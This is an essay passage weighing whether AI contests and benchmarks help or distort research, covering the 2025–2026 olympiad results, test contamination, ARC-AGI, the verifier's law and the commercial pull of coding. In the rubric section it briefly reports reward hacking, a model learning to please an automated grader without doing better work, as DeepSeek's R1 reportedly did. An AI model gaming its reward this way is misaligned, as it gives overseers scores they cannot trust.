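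Hardt also worries that models will become too capable for people to grade. AI judges are biased in their own favor. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded examples would. Among contests, this matters mainly for proofs, which some testers already use AI models to grade.

The cost of competing is a separate objection. Liberman credits shared tasks with lowering barriers to entry, but Hardt is drawn to the claim that benchmarks give big technology companies a structural advantage. Both seem right. OpenAI's core olympiad team had three people, and its final push lasted about two months, but it relied on the company's existing models, software and computing power. Yet Hardt was writing just after a smaller competitor, almost certainly DeepSeek, had shaken stock markets with its scores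 on reasoning benchmarks. A public score can get a little-known company noticed if it can afford to train a strong model.

### New problems for everyone at once

If nobody can know what a model has read, testers can use problems that didn't exist when it was trained. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, 2025) argue that competitions are the best available way to test AI because they can do this. Most of them work at Kaggle, which hosts competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

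Their starting point is that every major language model they had tested knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. They suggest treating a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it over the internet to a model. No published, fixed benchmark can meet that standard, so they would replace such benchmarks with a repeated procedure in which many teams attempt new problems at the same time.

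Kaggle has tried several ways to keep competitors from seeing the answers in advance. In a 2023 contest called CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out, and the organizers scored the predictions months later. For the AIMO Prize, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems. The Konwinski Prize tests whether models can fix real software problems. Its organizers froze the competing models for three months, then tested them on problems that programmers had reported in the meantime, a protection that SWE-bench Verified lacked.

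New data can still reveal the answers. In a contest to detect artificial signals hidden in radio-telescope recordings, the organizers processed the files in order of the correct answers and forgot to reset the timestamps. They also calculated the fake signals at lower numerical precision than the real background, which left a tiny but detectable difference. Sculley and colleagues think competitions cope with such mistakes better than other tests, because thousands of competitors look for any advantage and soon expose the flaws.

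A human contest helps show how hard its problems are, because hundreds of people attempt the same new problems under the same rules. Scientific American reports that 26 of the 630 students at the 2025 IMO scored higher than OpenAI's model. Without the students' results, it would be hard to tell whether the model's 35 points reflected a strong model or easy problems.

The argument holds only if the problems are new in substance as well as in wording. Contest problems often reuse familiar techniques, which is why students practice on old ones. If models did well on problems that resemble earlier ones and failed on the rest, a new contest would mostly measure how many old problems they had studied. There were signs of this in 2025. Wei thought models were good at problems that take many small steps and weaker at those that need a leap of insight, as the unsolved sixth problem did. The perfect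 scores of 2026 make this less of a worry, though each IMO has only six problems.

New problems also make scores harder to compare across years, because a 35 in 2025 and a 42 in 2026 come from different problems. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they value a trustworthy result more than a repeatable one. Kaggle's strongest safeguard is to run competitors' models on its own machines without a network connection. It cannot do this with the leading companies' secret models, because the companies would have to hand them over.

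Making a test harder whenever models improve also has drawbacks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers keep collecting new examples in response to the latest models. The proof doesn't apply directly to most contest organizers, who write problems for people, but it could become relevant if they start choosing problems to defeat AI, as AtCoder's organizers tried to do in 2026.

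The larger limitation is that a new problem rules out memorized answers but doesn't show that the contest measures anything useful. Sculley and colleagues describe one encouraging case, a competition to predict how quickly the mRNA molecules in vaccines break down. In four weeks, competitors improved on the best previous method by 25%, and their solutions also worked on much longer molecules. But that contest posed a problem vaccine researchers already had. Sculley and colleagues call for further study of how well competition results predict real-world performance in general.

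### General methods from hard problems

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said they achieved their 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) scores largely with general methods. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said there was "nothing that's very bespoke to IMO" in the company's system. Her colleague Noam Brown contrasted it with the years he had spent on single-game systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy. Google's model had some olympiad-specific help, but DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a version without it could reach the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*.

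There is good reason to expect work on olympiad proofs to lead to general methods. Proofs in ordinary language have no verifiable reward, so training a model on them requires a way to reward work that is hard to check, as is most of what people want done outside mathematics. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Wei giving this as one of his main reasons for thinking the result important. Proofs are a convenient place to start because experts can usually agree on whether one is correct, while readers may never agree about a poem. Similarly, OpenAI avoided Lean because people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can write in a formal language.

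The researchers' own account suggests, however, that the contest didn't produce the method. Brown said that Wei had been working on the technique for a while before the others joined him. It first attracted interest inside OpenAI because models were improving on tasks that are hard to check. Many colleagues were still skeptical, and two months before the contest one of them put the chance of a gold at less than one in three. The IMO probably sped up the work by giving the team a deadline and a result that would convince the doubters.

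The team had other reasons for choosing the IMO. Wei told Scientific American that they felt they "had a shot". He and Hsu had both competed in mathematics as students, and Hsu said the contest was well known among AI researchers. Sonya Huang, who interviewed the team for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, recalled that an IMO gold had been on the slides when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched the company to the firm in 2021. Hsu said the goal was to build general AI and better products, not to win competitions. She may well be right, but a famous medal would have appealed to OpenAI even if the methods had been of no use elsewhere.

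Hard problems don't always reward general methods. IBM beat Kasparov with chips designed for chess, and NVIDIA's winning IOI score in 2026 relied heavily on a procedure built around the contest's rules. Brown avoided a specialized system because he thought AI was improving too fast to justify years of work on one. If he was right, the olympiad rewarded general methods because they had become the quicker way to win. A contest in which specialized engineering still takes little work would encourage that instead.

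"General" can also describe either a training method or the model it produces. AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but each of its trained networks played only one game. A company could likewise use a general training method and still get a model that is good mainly at olympiad problems. The argument would fail if models trained this way improved at contests and at little else. Outsiders couldn't check this from the 2025 announcements, because OpenAI didn't disclose its training data or methods and DeepMind didn't say whether its approach would work in other fields.

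One forecast based on the olympiad results proved accurate. In July 2025, Junehyuk Jung, a Brown University mathematician visiting DeepMind, thought mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems, the South China Morning Post reported. OpenAI published its disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture ten months later. Wei was more cautious and called the Millennium Prize problems "still very far away", but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved one of them, Navier–Stokes. Olympiad success was therefore a better predictor of later progress than even Wei expected. That doesn't show that working on olympiads caused the later success, since larger models and more computing power could have produced both.

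### A check on companies' claims

A company can't choose the IMO's problems or decide which proofs are correct. Once the problems are public, outsiders can also test the company's products on them. Outside researchers did this in July 2025 with publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gizmodo reports that none scored more than 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19. OpenAI and Google had reached 35 with models they hadn't released, so customers could see that the models they were paying for scored far lower than the ones in the headlines.

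Tests by outsiders can also produce results that companies would rather not advertise. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the best AI model solved 6 of 10 previously unseen problems in a round of First Proof, the test written by research mathematicians, and fell short of top human experts. The result was soon out of date, but it gave readers an assessment of the models that didn't come from their makers.

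A contest restrains a company much less if the company can see its result before deciding whether to announce it. According to Axios, OpenAI tested its model on the 2025 IMO problems without officially entering, after seeing how well the model did on related tasks. The IMO said only that technology companies had "privately tested" their models, AFP (2025) reported, so the public doesn't know how many companies tried and didn't disclose their results. Suppose eight companies each have a one-in-four chance of gold and announce only successes. The chance of at least one announcement is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%, even though each company has a 75% chance of failing.

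The argument therefore depends on companies committing to contests before they know how they will do. The argument would be wrong if failed attempts regularly went unreported, or if independent testers usually got lower scores from the same models. Some contests require this commitment. OpenAI made it when it entered the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, where it lost publicly, though it stayed out of the algorithm division until its models were good enough.

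AI companies mostly pay for their own research and can skip contests they expect to lose. The groups in DARPA's speech program had less freedom to do so, because frequent testing was part of the program that funded them.

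## The case that contests distort research

Critics of contests make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Contests measure the wrong thing. To show this, critics need cases in which the score and the ability come apart, such as a system that scores well and then fails at other tasks that call for the same skill.
- Contests teach researchers little, even when the scores are accurate. The evidence would be winning systems whose success nobody can explain, or explanations that don't apply to anything else.
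- Contests crowd out other work. This is the hardest claim to support, because it requires a comparison with what researchers would have done otherwise.

Each claim can be true without the others. Chess tournaments measured playing strength accurately, for example, but McCarthy still complained that researchers had learned too little from them. The claims also call for different remedies. A better test would fix a bad measurement but could worsen crowding out, because more people would want to compete on it.

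### Skill that money can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. A developer can raise a system's score on almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or building in knowledge of the task. IBM built a great deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov but couldn't have learned checkers. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had.

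Suppose two students each get 12 questions right on the AIME, one after practicing on 50 old problems and the other after 5,000. The first student probably learns faster, but the scores don't show it. AI laboratories usually don't disclose how much practice their models had.

Deborah Raji and colleagues made a broader objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), arguing that no finite set of tasks can stand for general ability. Somebody has to choose what goes into a benchmark, and most of what people can do gets left out. Eriksson and colleagues quote the 2021 paper's warning that presenting a dataset as a general-purpose test is "ultimately dangerous and deceptive".

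There is good evidence that a system can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Eriksson and colleagues describe a system that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had mostly learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images containing drains. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested, or no definition at all.

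These failures are a reason to design tests more carefully, but they don't show that every contest measures the wrong thing. An olympiad is quite a good measure of the ability to solve olympiad problems, even if its scores are weaker evidence of mathematical ability as a whole.

Raji's argument is correct, but it applies equally to school exams and job interviews. Those are useful because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so a few tasks can reveal a good deal about a person. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of AI systems. A finite test can also disprove general ability, even though it can't prove it. If an AI system can't do a task that most people find easy, its ability isn't general. Chollet designed his own test to look for such tasks.

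### The critic's test becomes a leaderboard

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and specialized knowledge so that a system can't do well just by having read a lot.

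Companies and contestants pursued high scores on ARC much as they did on other benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on it. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, became a Kaggle competition. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on that year's contest, the winning entry scored 24.03% and relied heavily on synthetic data, which is training material generated by its developers. Chollet, who created ARC, had warned that developers could produce skill by supplying more training data, and the winners did much the same thing.

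Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, wrote that tests like ARC become "yet another benchmark" in practice, and that media attention makes the pursuit of top scores worse. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They doubted that ARC's benefits outweighed this harm.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without instructions. The leading AI systems scored below 1%, according to Chollet (2026).

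Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under one set of test conditions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. OpenAI advertised the model with the score, putting it in the opening paragraph of the release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, even though Chollet had designed ARC to expose the limits of high scores.

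By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The ARC-AGI-3 score again depended on the test conditions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the same model scored 70.3% under the foundation's standard conditions, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. On Kaggle, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware, the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 91.25%. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

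ARC's history suggests that any respected test with a public score will become a target, even if its designer tried to prevent this. The scores could still be informative, because each version contained tasks that people could do and AI systems mostly couldn't. But a version would stop being useful once the systems caught up. The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it has to keep replacing its tests.

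A score of 100% is harder to interpret. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the September result impressive but not proof of AGI in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He questioned how robust the model's skills were and expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that the contest's organizers link ARC-AGI-3 to AI's recent proofs in mathematics because both involve setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The proofs show that the models' abilities extend well beyond puzzles. But a computer can check a proof, so they don't resolve Marcus's doubt about open-ended work.

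### A race shows who won, but not why

The claim that contests teach little comes from the study of algorithms, where programs are far simpler than AI models. John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University complained that most experiments in the field resembled "track meets". A researcher would invent an algorithm, race it against existing ones on standard problems, and publish if it won. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) argued that these races show which algorithm is faster but not why, because competitors fill their programs with every clever trick they can think of.

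The difficulty grows quickly with the number of design choices. If two programs differ in ten of them, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, and a race between the programs tests only two. Hooker compared this to learning structural engineering by building whole bridges, each using every trick its designer knew. Engineers learn more by testing materials separately in a laboratory.

He illustrated the alternative with the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can make a list of statements all true. Take these four statements:

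- x or y
- x or not y
- not x or y
- not x or not y

If x is true, the last two statements require y to be both true and false. If x is false, the first two do too. So there is no solution, and a program can establish this by trying two branches. With hundreds of variables, the program's speed depends heavily on its branching rule, which picks the next variable and the value to try first.

Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations of why some branching rules work better than others: that good rules choose branches more likely to contain a solution, and that good rules simplify the remaining problem as much as possible. They modeled both explanations mathematically, used the models to predict which rules would do best, and then compared the rules in plain programs. The results contradicted the first explanation and fitted the second. Their programs were slower than some that others had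 already published, so by the usual standards the study had contributed nothing.

Hooker also thought that standard problems biased the field, so that "problems begin to design algorithms." Problems usually entered a benchmark because an existing algorithm had solved them well. New algorithms then had to do well on the same problems to get published, so an algorithm with different strengths would look like a failure.

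Much of this applies to current AI contests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents wrote and tested solutions, and another revised them. The entry also used a language model compressed to fit the permitted hardware, and further training on recorded runs. Frieder credits the result to many choices working together, not to any single component. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the entry's rank how much each choice contributed.

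Hooker conceded that the DIMACS challenges, a series of organized comparisons between algorithms, were "highly beneficial", partly because they got people interested in careful testing. He also accepted benchmarks as a way to assess finished products, but he complained that researchers had confused product development with research. By that standard, an AI company can properly enter a contest to see whether its model is competitive, but it shouldn't treat a win as an explanation of why the model does well.

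Contestants can also run controlled experiments on their own systems. NVIDIA's report on the International Olympiad in Informatics, for example, distinguishes the points gained through training from those gained through its contest-specific procedure. ARC Prize rewards explanations directly through a separate paper competition, which drew 708 submissions in 2026.

ARC also provides a good example of the kind of experiment Hooker wanted. He had warned that it was not obvious how much a tester should adjust each program before a race, and OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over this question in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI ran its own test with the reasoning preserved and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5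 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same setup for every company.

Hooker's advice was to stop looking for the one correct setting and to measure what different settings do. ARC Prize did this for GPT-6 Astra in September, varying both the setup and how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup: model keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Company's setup: model's reasoning carries over between moves |
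|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A single leaderboard entry would not have shown that the gain from extra effort differed between setups. In the standard setup, going from medium to maximum effort added 24.1 points. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning, the same change made almost no difference, although scores were already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

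Hooker's remedy is harder to apply to training large models. He pointed out that one person with a workstation could run experiments on algorithms at night, without asking for money. Nobody can train a leading language model that way, let alone train it a thousand times with different design choices. Researchers can still run controlled experiments on small models, or on the software around a large one.

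### How benchmarking became a sport

In the 1960s, sharing test data was mainly a way to check other people's claims. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) use three episodes about twenty years apart to trace how it later became a form of competition.

The first such benchmark began at Bell Labs, where W. H. Highleyman and a colleague wanted to compare programs that read handwriting. They asked 50 people to write the 26 letters and ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, inventors had tested their methods on their own data. One method that had recognized 78.4% of characters in its inventors' tests recognized only 19.6% of the shared set. Highleyman mailed copies to anyone who asked, and researchers adopted the data despite his warning that they were an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard.

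The second episode is DARPA's speech-recognition program of the 1980s. Orr and Kang emphasize how much it changed relations between researchers and funders. A separate government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the tests, so officials no longer had to rely on engineers' accounts of their progress. The researchers who had complained about constant testing were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined without DARPA money.

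The third is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released 100 million ratings from about 480,000 customers and put a live ranking online. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A team led by AT&T researchers reached the target in 2009.

Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms. The company's engineers decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of deploying it. Predicting ratings also mattered less by then, because Netflix had begun streaming films in 2007 and could see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished.

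By the time it ended, the Netflix Prize was clearly measuring the wrong thing. The scoring was accurate and Netflix had chosen the task, but the score left out the cost of running the system, and nobody updated the task as the business changed. The handwriting episode counts against the claim that contests distort research. Without Highleyman's shared characters, researchers might have kept believing in a method that failed on four characters out of five. Orr and Kang show that competition grew out of shared testing, but not that shared testing has to lead to competition.

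### What contests crowd out

In *State-of-the-Art* (2025), Alexander Campolo, a geographer at Durham University, argues that benchmarks have shortened AI researchers' sense of time. Researchers call the current best score the "state of the art". Campolo points out that the phrase used to begin with "present", as in a 1787 book on the present state of the art of navigation. A ranking shows who leads now, without reference to any final goal. When leading systems saturate a benchmark, researchers make a harder one and the ranking continues. Campolo argues that this encourages people to expect a future that resembles the present, with slightly higher scores.

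He also argues that a shared benchmark lets researchers put off their disagreements about how intelligence works, because they can still agree on which system scored higher. The drawback is that slow or unfashionable ideas get little attention while their scores are poor.

Campolo presents these claims as hypotheses, and he acknowledges that many people in AI talk constantly about a distant or radically different future. One test of his view would be whether researchers abandon long projects more often in fields with popular leaderboards. DARPA's speech program is a counterexample, because steady gains in its scores helped keep a very long project alive.

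Branford and Kraft are more concerned with power. They argue that whoever defines a win decides what other people work on, and that well-funded companies increasingly hold this power. Their clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organizations kept this secret until OpenAI had announced its o3 model's record score on it. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

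Branford and Kraft think that researchers who refuse to take part in this race are likely to face "significant professional costs". Someone who builds a system for a little-studied language, or who interviews people harmed by AI, has no top score to report, so other researchers may not see the work as progress. People who care about such problems therefore have to present them as benchmarks or accept less attention for their work.

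This seems plausible, but Branford and Kraft don't measure the harm. That would require comparing the careers of similar researchers who did and didn't pursue high scores. Their point about who defines a win applies less to olympiads than to benchmarks like FrontierMath, since the IMO set its rules long before AI companies took an interest. With olympiads, the companies' power comes from choosing which contests to enter and which results to publicize.

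Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards. They want a wider range of people to help choose those standards, and they want tests tied to particular places and uses. Such tests would probably be more relevant to the people they concern but would make systems harder to compare, which was the problem Highleyman set out to solve.

Some evidence points to neglected work. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that asked medical practitioners what they needed from AI and compared the answers with existing benchmarks. Most benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. However, this doesn't show that contests caused the neglect, because medical data are hard to obtain and the tasks might have been just as neglected without leaderboards.

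Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a good idea that the field overlooked. Most AI researchers neglected it for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems. But a contest helped to end that neglect in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin and many researchers soon took up the approach. A public score can help an unpopular method that is already good enough to win, but it does nothing for one that still needs ten years of work.

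## The case that contests only follow what can be checked and sold

AI companies may work on whatever they can easily check and sell, then show off the results in whichever contest suits them. If so, AI models would be about as good at mathematics and programming as they are now even if the IMO and Codeforces had never existed, and companies would advertise them some other way. Supporters and critics of contests both assume instead that contests change what companies do.

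In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand says that releasing a model without evaluations, and leaving customers to find out what it is good at, would be "a hard sell". But he also says that companies need evaluations to measure what their models can do, so the same test may guide a company's own decisions. To show that contests only follow those decisions, supporters of this view need to explain them by something other than contests. They point to how easily a capability can be checked and the money it can bring in.

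### The verifier's law

A finished Sudoku takes seconds to check and much longer to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei argued that differences of this kind largely determine what AI learns to do. (He worked at OpenAI but is not the Alexander Wei of its olympiad team.) Some tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others take longer to check. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

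His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a system can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
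5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

The speed of checking matters because training requires so many checks. DeepSeek checked 512 answers before each update to R1-Zero. If a human marker needed ten minutes for each, one update would require about 85 hours of marking, or more than two working weeks. A program can compare 512 numerical answers with an answer key almost instantly.

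The conditions give very different results for different kinds of work. Jason Wei discusses contest answers and code with tests, but the ratings for other kinds of work are rougher judgments.

| Task | Agreed answer | Fast to check | Many at once | Check matches quality | Easy to rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the answer, no for the reasoning | No, only right or wrong |
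| Proof in ordinary language | Mostly | No | Only with automated graders | Fairly well, with a good marking scheme | Partly, through partial credit |
| Code repair with tests | Mostly | Usually | Yes, with enough computers | Only as well as the tests do | Partly, by tests passed |
| Business plan | No | No, results take years | No | Poorly, because luck matters too | Only by opinion |
| Advice to a distressed person | No | No | No | Poorly, since bad advice can be comforting | Only by opinion |

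The AIME problem fails the last condition, as do most benchmarks. Jason Wei answers that averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples gives a continuous score. But that average ranks models, not solutions to a single problem. In practice, the training method used for R1 works with scores of only 1 or 0.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025. He wrote that programmers used to automate the tasks they could write rules for, whereas AI automates the tasks it can practice. To practice a task, a model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score. A model can easily start a code repair again because a computer can restore the original files, but a person who has acted on bad advice can't go back and try different advice.

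An AIME problem would therefore be an attractive training target even if nobody had heard of the exam. DeepSeek also trained R1 on regional contests that bring a company no prestige, and other developers have used verifiable rewards for document processing, which has no famous contest. Jason Wei's best example of the law is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the good ones. It works outside contests, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size.

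The medal probably mattered more for proofs written in ordinary language, which are slow to check. The companies may have wanted methods for other work that is hard to check, but the IMO's fame helps explain why they demonstrated those methods on olympiad problems.

The verifier's law is best read as a rule of thumb, because verifiability has no unit, so nothing can be literally proportional to it. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a task. A computer can instantly check a guess at a 20-character password, but a model can't learn to guess it, because every wrong guess gets the same score of zero. Jason Wei allows for this partly through his fifth condition and partly by limiting his prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

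His historical evidence has a similar weakness. He says that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, but also that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade met his first four conditions. That leaves few popular benchmarks that don't meet the conditions for comparison. Still, if he is right about the reason for this pattern, it supports the shop-window view. Being easy to check would make a task both popular as a benchmark and easy to train on, so benchmarks and progress would appear together even if the benchmarks caused none of the progress.

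### Coding pays

The commercial explanation is simplest for programming. OpenAI's Codex already powered GitHub Copilot when DeepMind published AlphaCode in 2022, so companies didn't need a contest to learn that programmers might want AI.

Anthropic's figures show how large the business has become. The company released its coding agent, Claude Code, publicly in May 2025, according to a company announcement quoted in Willison (2026). By February 2026 the product's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was more than $2.5 billion, over twice what it had been six weeks earlier. The company's total run rate was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), so Claude Code accounted for about 18%. Programming's full share was probably higher, because other companies pay to use Anthropic's models in their own coding tools.

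Its competitors were also earning a good deal from programming. *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, by the market-research firm Sacra, estimates that in January 2026 OpenAI's coding agent, also called Codex, had annualized revenue of $1 billion, and that Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had $2 billion. Office work seems to bring in less per user. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users of Claude who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average.

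AI companies also use programming tools themselves. Sacra credits Anthropic's rapid growth partly to using its coding model to build other products faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company with that plan would want excellent programming models even if it sold no coding products.

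A company can also earn less when its models do well on tests but disappoint customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He attributes this partly to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI had an impressive new one, though he also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

These figures make it hard to believe that AI companies would neglect programming without the IOI or the ICPC. They are weaker evidence about how the companies chose their targets. Claude Code's billions in revenue came after years of work on coding contests, and that work may have produced some of the skill customers now pay for. A better test would be how companies divide their training effort, which can't be determined from revenue.

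Mathematics fits the commercial explanation less well, since hardly anyone pays for olympiad proofs. Ease of checking doesn't explain the effort on its own, because chess is even easier to check and companies have put little effort into making their general-purpose models play it well. The most likely reason for the difference is that companies expect mathematical training to improve reasoning they can sell. The commercial explanation therefore depends on whether training on olympiad problems improves performance on paid work. If the improvement were small, prestige would be a better explanation for the effort.

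### Work that is hard to check

The verifier's law also implies that AI's abilities will be uneven. Jason Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), announcing a new research organization that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks".

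They are concerned with forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. They accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify, and most tests of that ability use such tasks. Their separate project, CRUX, tests AI agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers the agents wrote about it.

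That result is evidence of a gap, but it can't show whether the gap is growing. That would take repeated tests of the same kind, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run with newer models. The result also doesn't establish what causes the gap. Critics who think contests distort research would expect one too, because contests direct effort toward problems with clear answers.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example that suggests the problem extends to medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, for instance by computer simulation. Most of the tasks that fare badly in the table raise the same question of whether they could be checked faster. Some might be hard to check mainly because nobody has yet built a good way to do it.

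### Someone has to pay for the checking

The main objection to the shop-window view is that ease of checking isn't a fixed fact that companies simply follow, because people can make a task checkable. Jason Wei himself explains that preparation can make checking easier. A contest answer is trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and code is much easier to check with thorough tests.

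Making a task checkable can take considerable work. DeepMind, for example, generated tests for AlphaCode and translated problems into Lean for AlphaProof. Code repairs and proofs now look naturally checkable partly because people spent years making them checkable.

Companies can extend this to less exact work with rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth a number of points, and a language model can act as the grader. A rubric for a business plan might look like this:

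| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the price and the cost of making each unit | 2 |
| Compares the product with two real competitors | 2 |
| States how much cash the business needs before it breaks even | 3 |
| Contains a revenue forecast whose figures add up | 3 |

A plan that meets every criterion except the third scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Training software can use such scores as it uses the 1s and 0s for contest answers. The rubric makes checking faster, allows many checks at once and lets the plans be ranked. It can't make people agree on what a good plan is, and a plan with full marks can still fail because nobody wants the product. The model may also learn to get high scores from the grader without writing better plans, as R1 did when DeepSeek rewarded it for seeming helpful.

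The IMO's marking schemes are rubrics too, and they work well because mathematicians mostly agree on what a proof needs. People who counsel others in distress agree less about what to say, and much of their skill lies in noticing what a particular person needs.

Developers also build simulated workplaces, which copy an office's software and fill it with invented customers, emails and accounts. They ask a model to do a job such as refunding an order, and a program checks whether the right customer received the right amount and whether anything else changed. The developers can reset the workplace and run the job thousands of times. But they have to build each workplace and decide what counts as success, and a program that checks the refund may miss a rude email to the customer.

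AI companies have good reason to pay for such tools. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the investment firm Wing VC, describes mathematics and code as a perfect fit for verifiable rewards but warns that much valuable work isn't easy to verify. Anthropic already sells an agent for office work, Claude Cowork, and Rijo reports that customers adopted it faster than they had Claude Code at the same stage. Money can therefore draw companies toward work that is hard to check. In those cases the two parts of the shop-window view conflict, because the work can be sold but not easily checked.

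Because people have to build the means of checking answers, prestige could affect which ones they build. DeepMind aimed its work with Lean at the IMO, while the tasks that medical practitioners most urgently wanted had no benchmark. This weakens the claim that contests only follow what can be checked and sold. But what can be checked doesn't depend on choice alone, because some things are far harder to check than others. A company can pay people to write tests for a program, but however much it spends, it can't find out this year how a diet affects people after twenty years.

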